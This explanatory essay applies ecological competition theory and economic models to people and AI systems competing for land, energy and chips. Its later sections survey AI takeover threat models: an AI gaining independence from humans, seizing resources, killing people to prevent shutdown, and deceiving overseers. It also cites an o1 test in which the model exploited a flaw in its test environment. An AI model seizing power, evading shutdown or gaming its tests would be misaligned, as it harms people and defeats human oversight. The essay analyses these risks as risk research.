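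Grid operators can also separate the two supplies by rule. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes a proposal under which PJM would leave large data centres that bring no capacity of their own out of the shared auction and cut their power first. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. Data centres with their own gas power stations would still buy turbines and gas in the same markets as everyone else, so the rule would reduce the overlap but not end it.

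### Memory chips

People also buy chips, and this overlap has had a large effect. The same companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI hardware needs and the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops, and they have been moving production to the more profitable AI memory. Their factories are a shared input much like the 24 units, and total capacity grows slowly.

Revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes both, rose 369 percent in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from selling more of the expensive AI memory, but the price of ordinary memory has risen steeply too. A Hong Kong shopkeeper quoted in *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*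 (2026) said that the price of 16 gigabytes had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500.

Phone makers have passed on the cost or sold fewer phones. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide smartphone shipments fell 22 percent to 255.3 million in the third quarter, a record drop. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecasts an average phone price of $581 for the whole year, up 27.6 percent. Part of that increase comes from manufacturers dropping their cheapest phones, so the price of any given model rises less.

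Poorer buyers lose the most from this. Phones under $100 sold 171 million units, roughly one phone in seven, and Popal expects them to become "permanently uneconomical", as Lamba reported in *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026). In February, IDC expected the market to begin recovering in 2027, but by October it expected no recovery before 2028. Samsung's finance chief expects memory shortages to deepen in 2027 and supplies to stay tight through 2028.

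This shortage shows how quickly manufacturers can move a shared input from consumer products to AI hardware when AI companies pay more, even while total production is still growing. It does not bring people closer to the minimum food and water they need, because they can live without a new phone.

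## What happens when people and AI systems bid for the same inputs

AI companies have already outbid phone makers for memory, and several economists have asked whether the owners of AI could also outbid people for land and energy.

The economist Noah Smith gave a hopeful but conditional answer in the newsletter Noahpinion in 2024, and republished it with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people can, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least.

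### A limit that only AI systems face

Suppose an hour with a human doctor is worth $200 to the patient, and an AI using a certain amount of computing power could provide an appointment worth $1,000. The same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead. Using it for the appointment would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

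The example works because computing power is scarce. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that binds AI but not people, whose brains and muscles need no chips. How much it protects the doctor depends on the price of computing power. An employer who needs someone for the appointment will compare the profit from each option:

| Price of the computing power | Profit from using AI | Most the employer would pay the doctor |
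|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$1,000 | $200 |
| $900 | $100 | $100 |
| $800 | $200 | $0 |

Smith doesn't expect abundant computing power to have this effect. A society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for it, so the cost of diverting AI to a lesser job rises "without limit". *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a different result with a formal model. When computing power is the constraint on automation, its value falls as it becomes more plentiful, then settles at a fixed level above zero. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This supports Smith's claim that people would keep earning something, but not the claim that their pay would keep rising with society's wealth.

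Energy is different because people need it too. Smith concedes that if companies could make more computing power just by using more energy, their owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. He mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops for distant buyers may have made worse.

A chip shortage could prevent this, but only if it stops AI's growth before land runs short. In the earlier illustration with 24 units of land, if there are only enough chips to use the electricity from 12 units, AI's owners have no reason to bid for more land, however rich they are, and people keep the other 12. If chip factories expand until AI can use 21 units, people could be left with 3, too few to survive on.

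Smith thinks the chip limit may well last. Under Rock's Law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so the increase must come from bottlenecks specific to chip making. But this rise in cost, about 19 percent a year, has not stopped the supply of chips from growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold per year.

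The blogger Steve Newman pressed Smith on this by email in 2024 and later published the exchange in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why an owner interested only in growth would not put every spare resource into more chip factories, including the land and materials that keep people alive. Smith replied that this depends on technology. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) supports Newman's side. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, but companies can build more of both, while they cannot make more land, minerals or sunlight.

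If no natural limit lasts, governments could impose one. Smith told Newman that limiting the energy that goes to data centres would be enough to stop AI from crowding people out, without many separate rules to protect jobs. In the 2026 clarifications, he presents his whole argument as a case for a limit of this kind, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In the land example, a rule that kept AI to 12 units would have the same effect as the chip shortage. Smith and Newman also agreed that a country could instead nationalise its natural resources and share out the income, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. People might then have no conventional jobs, but they could live on that income.

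### Why comparative advantage did not save horses

The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). New technology had often created work for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, for instance, but horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then tractors and lorries became able to do virtually every job a horse could do, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85 percent.

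*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, which tells this history, explains the fall with the example of a farmer who owns one horse and one tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. At 20 cents per ton-mile, that extra haulage earns the farmer $2 a day. If the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

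The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses were still replaced. Smith's explanation is that stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, and both had become more profitable in other uses. In terms of resource-ratio theory, horses were displaced without running short of food, because their owners moved shared inputs, land and time, to other uses.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) applies the same reasoning to people. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. When only people compete for work, wages cannot stay below the cost of keeping a worker alive, because the number of workers would fall. If AI can do all the same work, wages can fall as far as the cost of running the AI, which may be lower. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling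 below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Present prices give a rough idea of that floor. Suppose one chip could do one person's job. If the chip costs $34,000, lasts five years and uses $3,300 to $4,400 of electricity a year, including its share of the data centre's use, it costs about $10,000 to $11,000 a year, before the price of servers and buildings. An employer would pay a person no more than that for the same work. If the chip worked day and night and replaced four people, the limit would be under $3,000 per person. Either sum would buy enough food at today's prices but would not cover rent in most rich cities.

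Barnett's conclusion depends heavily on AI being able to replace people equally well in every job. Tabarrok (2025) points out in *What About The Horses?* that if AI is a perfect substitute for people in the economist's sense, a system that replaces ten programmers must also replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other, and Tabarrok thinks people and AI differ much more. People can also use new technology to produce more, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. Tabarrok admits that capable robots would weaken the argument, particularly if AI brought little other technological progress.

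Economic Forces looks at what people do with the money that automation saves them. Suppose AI does all the work in 85 percent of the economy, and people spend the other 15 percent on services such as elder care and live performance, where wages make up at least 30 percent of the price. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent of all spending. If they receive about 60 percent today, an economy about 13 times as large would pay them the same total. But those wages would buy less food if AI had made land more expensive. The calculation also assumes that the buyers are people, and AI systems spending on their own behalf would have little use for elder care.

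### When more machines raise wages

More machines can make each worker more productive, as they have for two centuries. Trammell shows how the effect depends on two things: how closely machines can replace workers, and whether something else, such as land, is scarce. In three of Trammell's formulas, K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, and the wage is the extra output from a little more labour. With L set at 1 and productivity held fixed, they give:

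| Output | What the formula describes | Wage when K = 3 | Wage when K = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | Machines can produce alone, but workers and machines still help each other | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| K + L | Machines replace workers perfectly | 1 | 1 |
| √(K + L) | Machines replace workers perfectly, and land is scarce | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the wage quadruples while labour's share of output falls from 37 to 9 percent. A collapse in labour's share, which nearly every model of full automation predicts, is therefore poor evidence that wages will fall. Trammell finds that wages reliably fall only when machines are close to perfect substitutes for workers and scarce resources also hold back production. Wages may also fall in other cases, for instance if investors switch from buying tools that help workers to buying machines that replace them.

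Land and other natural resources receive only a small share of income today, so Trammell considers their effect on wages weak for now. But a small share can matter over time. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. Wages rose indefinitely when people could build more of everything except workers. When a fixed resource received 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarce enough to earn more than an equal amount of machinery. This simulation leaves out faster innovation, which raised wages rapidly in another of their simulations.

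### Korinek's model of two populations

Unlike those models, which treat AI as equipment, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats it as a second population, which makes its model much closer to Tilman's. People and machines in this model both absorb resources and do the work that produces them.

Each population changes from one period to the next according to a growth function, G:

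next population = G(x)·N

N is the present population and x is the amount each individual absorbs. When G is 1 the population holds steady, and Korinek calls the amount at which this happens subsistence. In the simplest version, people and AI systems live on a single product, which they make together using something in fixed supply:

output = T^α·(NP + z·NAI)^(1 − α)

T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy. NP and NAI are the numbers of people and AI systems, and z is how much work one AI system does compared with one person. In a competitive market, owners of the fixed factor receive a share α of output, and the rest pays for work.

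The following numbers are illustrative and not Korinek's. Let there be 100 units of land, set α at one half, and let each person and each AI system need 1 unit of output. Real landowners receive far less than half of output, but this makes the arithmetic easy:

output = 10·√(NP + z·NAI)

People on their own reach a population of 100, which produces and uses 100 units. If an AI system works only as well as a person, adding one raises output by half a unit but uses a whole unit. The land can then support 100 people and AI systems combined, so each AI system replaces one person.

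Once z passes 2, an extra AI system produces more than it uses, and having some AI systems allows the land to support more people. With z at 6, the land can support up to 180 people alongside 120 AI systems, or 600 AI systems and no people. Korinek calls the range of efficient combinations the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until resources run short.

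Where the economy ends up on this frontier depends on who owns the land. With 180 people and 120 AI systems, output is 300. One more AI system would add 1 unit, exactly what it needs, but one more person would add only a sixth of a unit. People earn 30 units in wages and receive the other 150 as landowners. If each population spends its income only on itself, other divisions of the land give these results:

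| Share of the land people own | People | AI systems | Wage, as a share of what a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 120 | 17% |
| 50% | 129 | 331 | 11% |
| 10% | 31 | 541 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 8% |

In every row, people would die out if they had only their wages. Korinek notes that the best outcome for people could occur even if the AI systems were legally free, so long as the systems owned no land and earned only enough to maintain themselves.

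Korinek then assumes that machines keep getting more productive and concludes that wages and the human population both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems gain no property rights, if AI has no use for the fixed inputs that people's goods require, or if AI needs something that only human labour can provide. The second exception is the economic version of competitors using separate resources, and it is hard to meet because producing food and generating electricity can both take up land.

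The exception for property rights looks stricter than it needs to be. In the example, a population that permanently keeps a tenth of the land has 31 people when z is 6. If z rises to 60, their wage falls below 1 percent of what they need, but the rent on their land rises enough to support 288 people. Without trade, they could still support 10 people by farming that land themselves. Korinek's result therefore seems to require that people eventually lose both their land and their value as workers.

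### How people might lose their land, and ways to prevent it

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe what might happen if people did not or could not own superintelligent AI. In their scenario, AI at first mainly raises the price of things most people hardly need, such as silicon, and people as a whole gain from what it produces. As AI systems multiply, they compete with people for land and energy, and people can afford less and less of either.

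The human population could shrink without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people might have fewer children because they could not afford the space and education they wanted for them. This fits today's rich countries better than a food shortage does. The human isocline would then depend partly on people's expectations, much as the AI isocline now depends on investors' expectations.

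People would begin with most of the land but would have reasons to sell it. AI systems might offer a high price because they could earn more from it, and they might be more patient than people. A family that sold its farm could live well for a generation and leave its grandchildren with nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest forbidding people to sell some of their holdings to AI, which would create a human "reservation". People use energy up, so they would need permanent rights to a continuing supply.

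A regular income could serve the same purpose if it rose with prices. A fixed payment that once bought a year's food would buy only half as much if rising land prices doubled the cost of food. Governments could fund the income by taxing income from land, and the tax would not reduce the amount of land. Korinek lists steering technological progress as a third policy, besides a subsistence income and a reservation.

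Scarcity might also ease for a long time. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy Earth receives from the sun, and AI might find ways to capture more.

Restrepo is more optimistic because people already own the scarce resources. If computing power and human skill were the only scarce inputs, a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before, so total wages could not fall. This argument fails if the zone needs land that AI's owners want. Restrepo replies that the income from that land also belongs to people, so wages and land income together would still rise.

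That is true of people as a group, but a worker with no land gains nothing from a higher rent and has to pay it. If one person in ten owned all the land in the example with 180 people, the rest would have only their wages, a sixth of what they need. Ownership of AI may be even more concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that some of the leading AI companies have been open to a sovereign investor but not to an ordinary pension saver. It argues that under full automation, a steep worldwide tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. Barnett expects people to live on dividends, welfare or charity if wages collapse, and does not predict mass starvation. Whether people have enough to live on therefore depends at least as much on who receives the income from AI as on how much work AI leaves them.

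### What has no counterpart in ecology

Several ideas in these models match parts of resource-ratio theory fairly well:

| In economics | In resource-ratio theory | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Producer-specific constraint | A limiting resource that only one consumer uses | Companies can invest to relax the constraint |
| Fixed factor | Shared input | Owners decide what to use it for |
| Subsistence | R* | Subsistence is an amount each individual receives, while R* is a level left in the habitat |
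| Malthusian frontier | The populations possible when S1 + S2 = 24 | AI's work can raise what the land yields |
| Wages, rent and ownership | None | |

In Tilman's theory, a consumer that needs more of a shared limiting resource than its competitor loses, even if it was there first. The loser has no claim to any of what the winner takes. In Korinek's model, people can be far worse than AI at every kind of work and still maintain a population of 180, because they own the land and everyone who uses it has to pay them. Property rights can therefore protect a population that would disappear under resource-ratio theory.

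Trade also changes the result. Algae that compete for phosphate only make it scarcer for each other, but in Korinek's model, adding productive AI systems raises the number of people from 100 to 180. The closest case in ecology is a microbe that lives on another's by-product. The microbe that makes the by-product releases it whether or not it gets anything back, whereas people and AI's owners trade only if both expect to gain. Their trade can still harm someone else, such as a tenant whose landlord gets a better offer from a solar developer.

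In a market, a small population can also take a large share of resources if its members can spend enough money. A few algae cannot use up much phosphate, but a few AI systems with rich owners could bid up the price of land enough to displace many people.

As long as people own AI, the competitors in these bidding contests are all people. A household that loses its water or its farm to a data centre loses it to the company's shareholders and customers, and a diagram with one isocline for people and another for AI systems would count both the winners and the losers as people. Smith worries that AI may one day demand to own its means of production. It would then be a separate competitor of the kind Tilman's diagram describes, and people's property would protect them only if AI systems respected it.

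## Whether AI systems could expand elsewhere or would leave people enough

Tilman's diagram takes the supply point as given, because algae cannot add phosphate to their own lake. People can increase their supply of resources by irrigating fields and building power stations, and capable AI systems might do the same. Whoever controls the supply of a resource can help or harm a competitor by changing that supply, even without consuming any of the resource.

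In one case, people and AI systems need different resources, and neither uses the other's. Each needs its own resource at a level of 4, so from (12, 12) both populations settle at 8.

| Change in supply | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| People cut the electricity supply to 3 | 8 | 0 |
| AI systems cut the food and water supply to 3 | 0 | 8 |

People run the farms, power stations and chip factories today, so for now only they could make a cut like this.

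### How long AI systems will need people

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would doom itself by killing everyone, because people repair the electricity grid and make its spare parts. Chips also wear out, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in the minds of engineers, who learn it on the job.

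Worn-out chips would probably not be the first problem, because most power stations would stop much sooner without fuel deliveries and repairs.

An AI could try to learn all the necessary skills first. AI Impacts replies that it would have to practise them, and that people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one deceiving them. That is true, but the practice might not alarm anyone if companies were paying for it.

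Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. In the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra defines this as a population that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would need robots to mine quartz, make chips and maintain power stations. An AI capable of running a power station would still depend on people if nobody had given it the robots to do so.

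Cotra and Lee (2026), in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree mainly about robots. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Lee thinks that no robot comes close to the human hand, and that repairs matter as much as skill, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth having. He gives the example of Starship's pavement delivery robots, which worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere.

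Cotra thinks robots' bodies are a smaller problem than the software controlling them. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have built 100 million in about 13 years. Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to that many robots, but he doesn't think anyone has a good enough prototype yet. Their forecasts differ so much partly because they disagree about whether those 10 to 20 years have begun.

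Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those jobs, because making more chips is so profitable.

Even complete dependence would protect only the people AI systems needed. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population, and 80 million would be 1 percent of humanity. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and many others, so the number of people needed is higher, but probably still much smaller than the whole population.

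AI systems could need very few people long before they needed none. Cotra worries that once a few thousand were enough, AI systems could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to keep operating without people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take its time, keeping the people it needed until machines replaced them.

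Being useful can protect a much weaker party for a long time. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because bees pollinate crops. Farmers would have less reason to protect bees if a machine could pollinate crops more cheaply, just as they had less reason to keep horses once they could buy tractors.

### Bardi's treeline

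The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi expects people and AI systems to end up living mostly apart. His essay *The Limits to AIs* (2026), written "with Claude", starts from Gause's experiments and argues that AI systems can compete with people without wanting anything. AI systems need land for solar panels and people need it for crops, so people could be "paneled out".

Bardi compares this to trees and grass on a mountain. Trees shade out grass lower down, but above the treeline it is too cold for trees, so the grass survives. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have traditionally lived. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people.

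The comparison is imperfect because solar panels work in cloudy places, whereas trees cannot grow above the treeline. A panel in Germany produces roughly half as much electricity as one in the Sahara. Bardi accepts that AI systems could cover these cloudier areas too, but he expects them to go where the resources are better. But a growing population would fill the best sites first and then move to the rest. If the area of solar panels tripled every five years, they would cover all the land about two years after filling the best 65 percent of it.

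Bardi thinks AI would stop before then mainly because much more energy is available in space. A solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, while he puts the best sites on Earth at about 200 on average. The first figure is sound, and *When to compute in space* (2025) gives 1,366. Bardi describes the 200 watts as what remains "after all losses", but it can only be the sunlight reaching the panel, since an ordinary panel would turn it into about 40 watts of electricity.

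| Location | Average sunlight, watts per square metre | Electricity from a panel that converts 20 percent | Advantage of orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit | 1,360 | 272 | |
| Very sunny desert | 250 | 50 | 5 times |
| Bardi's figure for the best sites | 200 | 40 | 7 times |
| Cloudy northern country | 110 | 22 | 12 times |

Bardi thinks the effective advantage is ten to fifteen times. That is about right for a cloudy country but too high for a desert, where he expects AI's panels on Earth to be.

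Energy is a small part of a data centre's cost, so more sunlight would not necessarily make orbit cheaper. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Five years of free energy would save about $3 billion, or 5 to 9 percent of the construction cost. A satellite could save more by replacing buildings, cooling systems and electrical equipment. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the cost of that infrastructure on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, which is $10 billion to $40 billion for a gigawatt.

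Whether those savings would cover the cost of getting to orbit depends on launch prices. Van Berkel takes Elon Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite and an expected launch price of $200 per kilogram, at which launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion. But the new generation of SpaceX's Starlink satellites weighs two tonnes for the same 100 kilowatts, which doubles the cost. At $2,000 per kilogram, a price closer to those of recent large rockets, launching a gigawatt of them would cost $40 billion, which is what many complete data centres on the ground cost. Google's design study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), also finds that power in orbit would cost roughly the same as on the ground only if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram.

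Bardi says engineers can solve the problems of heat and radiation, and he is probably right. A radiator at 97°C gives off about 1,060 watts per square metre, so a 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 94 square metres of radiating surface, much less than its 250 square metres of solar panels. This ideal figure leaves out the heat that the radiator absorbs from the sun and Earth. Google has tested its AI chips in a proton beam and judged that they could tolerate five years of radiation behind shielding.

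After those five years, satellites like these reach the end of their lives and burn up in the atmosphere, which Bardi does not discuss. A 1-gigawatt constellation weighing 10,000 tonnes would lose an average of 2,000 tonnes a year this way. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes a year left enough aluminium oxide in the air to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C. Musk has talked of launching a million tonnes a year. AI systems in orbit could therefore still affect people's habitat.

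Some AI work might also have to stay on the ground. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and laser links between satellites carry much less data than the cables in a data centre. Van Berkel concludes that running trained models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive.

Companies nevertheless plan to build in orbit on a large scale. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to launch a million data-centre satellites and Blue Origin 51,600. Google launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 for a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The satellite generates about 1 kilowatt and can run one of its four AI chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that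 Google's head of data-centre energy thinks data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. The test project's leader doesn't expect orbit to become cheaper within five years.

Even if costs fell far enough, AI systems would still need minerals. Bardi suggests that they could mine the Moon, Mars and asteroids, but he expects them to take most of the minerals left on Earth too. People would live by recycling the ruins of earlier cities, perhaps in a farming society with a smaller population. In his scenario, people and AI systems have separate energy supplies but still share the minerals.

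AI systems that gain a new supply in space also have no reason to give up land they already use. In resource-ratio theory, a consumer keeps growing wherever it can more than break even, however good its other habitats are. Bardi's scenario therefore depends on AI systems choosing to leave people enough. He thinks they will, because he believes a superior intelligence has to be merciful, though he calls this part of the essay highly speculative.

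### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, thinks the size of the solar system gives people no protection. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), imagines AI systems surrounding the sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap. With r as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the sun, the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is:

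πr²/(4πd²) = (6.4 million metres)²/[4 × (150 billion metres)²] = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about half a billionth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't buy the sunlight by trading with AI systems, just as nobody can get $77 from Arnault for a biscuit if he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Comparative advantage doesn't show that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. European settlers, for example, could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but they often gained more by taking it.

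The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, since people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. But Yudkowsky uses it only against the claim that AI systems will spare people because the solar system is large. If AI systems cared about people, he says, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. The 800 gigawatts that people get from food is only about a 200,000th of the sunlight reaching Earth.

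Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI system that wants nearly all the sunlight. He expects companies to build such systems because the AI that works hardest on difficult problems is the most profitable. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but is much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources for itself.

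### Whether slight concern would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) makes the best case that people might survive if AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seized effectively all power. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that if the systems had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion.

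But Greenblatt thinks even a very slight concern could be enough. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Nearly all the resources AI systems could eventually reach are in other galaxies, so they would lose less than a billionth of the total through the delay. Preserving Earth as well would probably also mean giving up less than a billionth. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky therefore roughly agree that AI systems would have to give up very little, but disagree about how likely the systems are to do so.

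Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI would have some small motive to spare people at 85 percent. It might care slightly about them, or expect some other civilisation to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it exists and works (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). One commenter on the essay put the chance of a small motive at 10 to 15 percent at most, which would cut the result to about 10 percent. Neither has direct evidence about how such an AI would behave.

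A small motive might fail if the AI was impatient enough to put a high value on the lost month, or if it never acted on such a minor goal. It could also fail if several AI systems were racing each other, because any that left land to people might fall behind a rival that took everything. Similarly, in Tilman's theory, a consumer that leaves some of a resource unused loses to one that can live on less.

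"Slight concern" can also mean two different things, and Greenblatt's argument depends on the first. An AI might set aside a share of everything it owns for people. Even a millionth would be a thousand times what it needed to spare them. Or the AI might compare outcomes and choose the one it values more. If it valued Earth at a thousandth of a galaxy, and sparing Earth meant giving up one of its billions of galaxies, it would keep the galaxy.

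Even then, people might lose most of what they have. AI systems could keep them alive in shelters while destroying the oceans and the rest of the living world. On the diagram, the human population would stay above zero, but only because AI systems supplied its food and water.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly guesses, in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. But he thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

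### Appetite, restraint and conflict

Consumers in Tilman's theory use resources only to replace losses and to grow, whereas the AI systems Yudkowsky describes want far more than they need to keep running. In the illustration with 24 units of land, 12 units support 8 AI systems and leave enough for 8 people. If the AI systems stayed at 8 but took the other 12 units for a project of their own, people would die out even though the two populations' needs were compatible. The nearest idea in the theory is luxury consumption, but that is a fixed amount for each new individual.

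The theory leaves out restraint as well. Unlike algae, people can decide to have fewer offspring than their food supply would support, as many in rich countries do. AI systems might also be content with little. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could give AI systems inexpensive things they want, such as training that reinforces their behaviour. It warns that this will not work indefinitely, because AI systems vastly more powerful than people would still be at high risk of taking control. An AI with modest wants might do so just to ensure that nobody could take away what it had.

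AI systems might kill people for reasons unrelated to resources, such as to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival AI. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. About 15 of those percentage points come from industrial expansion, so competition for resources accounts for about three fifths of the risk. Most of the rest comes from killing during the takeover or from AI systems that actively want people dead. Overall, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if AI systems take over.

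John Clark Levin (2026) replied that this underestimates how hard people would fight. If people saw AI systems making Earth uninhabitable, they would fight back rather than die as a side effect, and would either win early or become a threat that the AI had reason to eliminate. Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, with little chance of anything in between, and estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average.

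Levin also doubts that AI systems would weigh gains and losses as carefully as Greenblatt assumes, since today's models often misbehave after becoming confused or adopting a malicious persona. Such an AI might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so, so people would get little protection from its dependence on them or from how little it would give up by sparing them.
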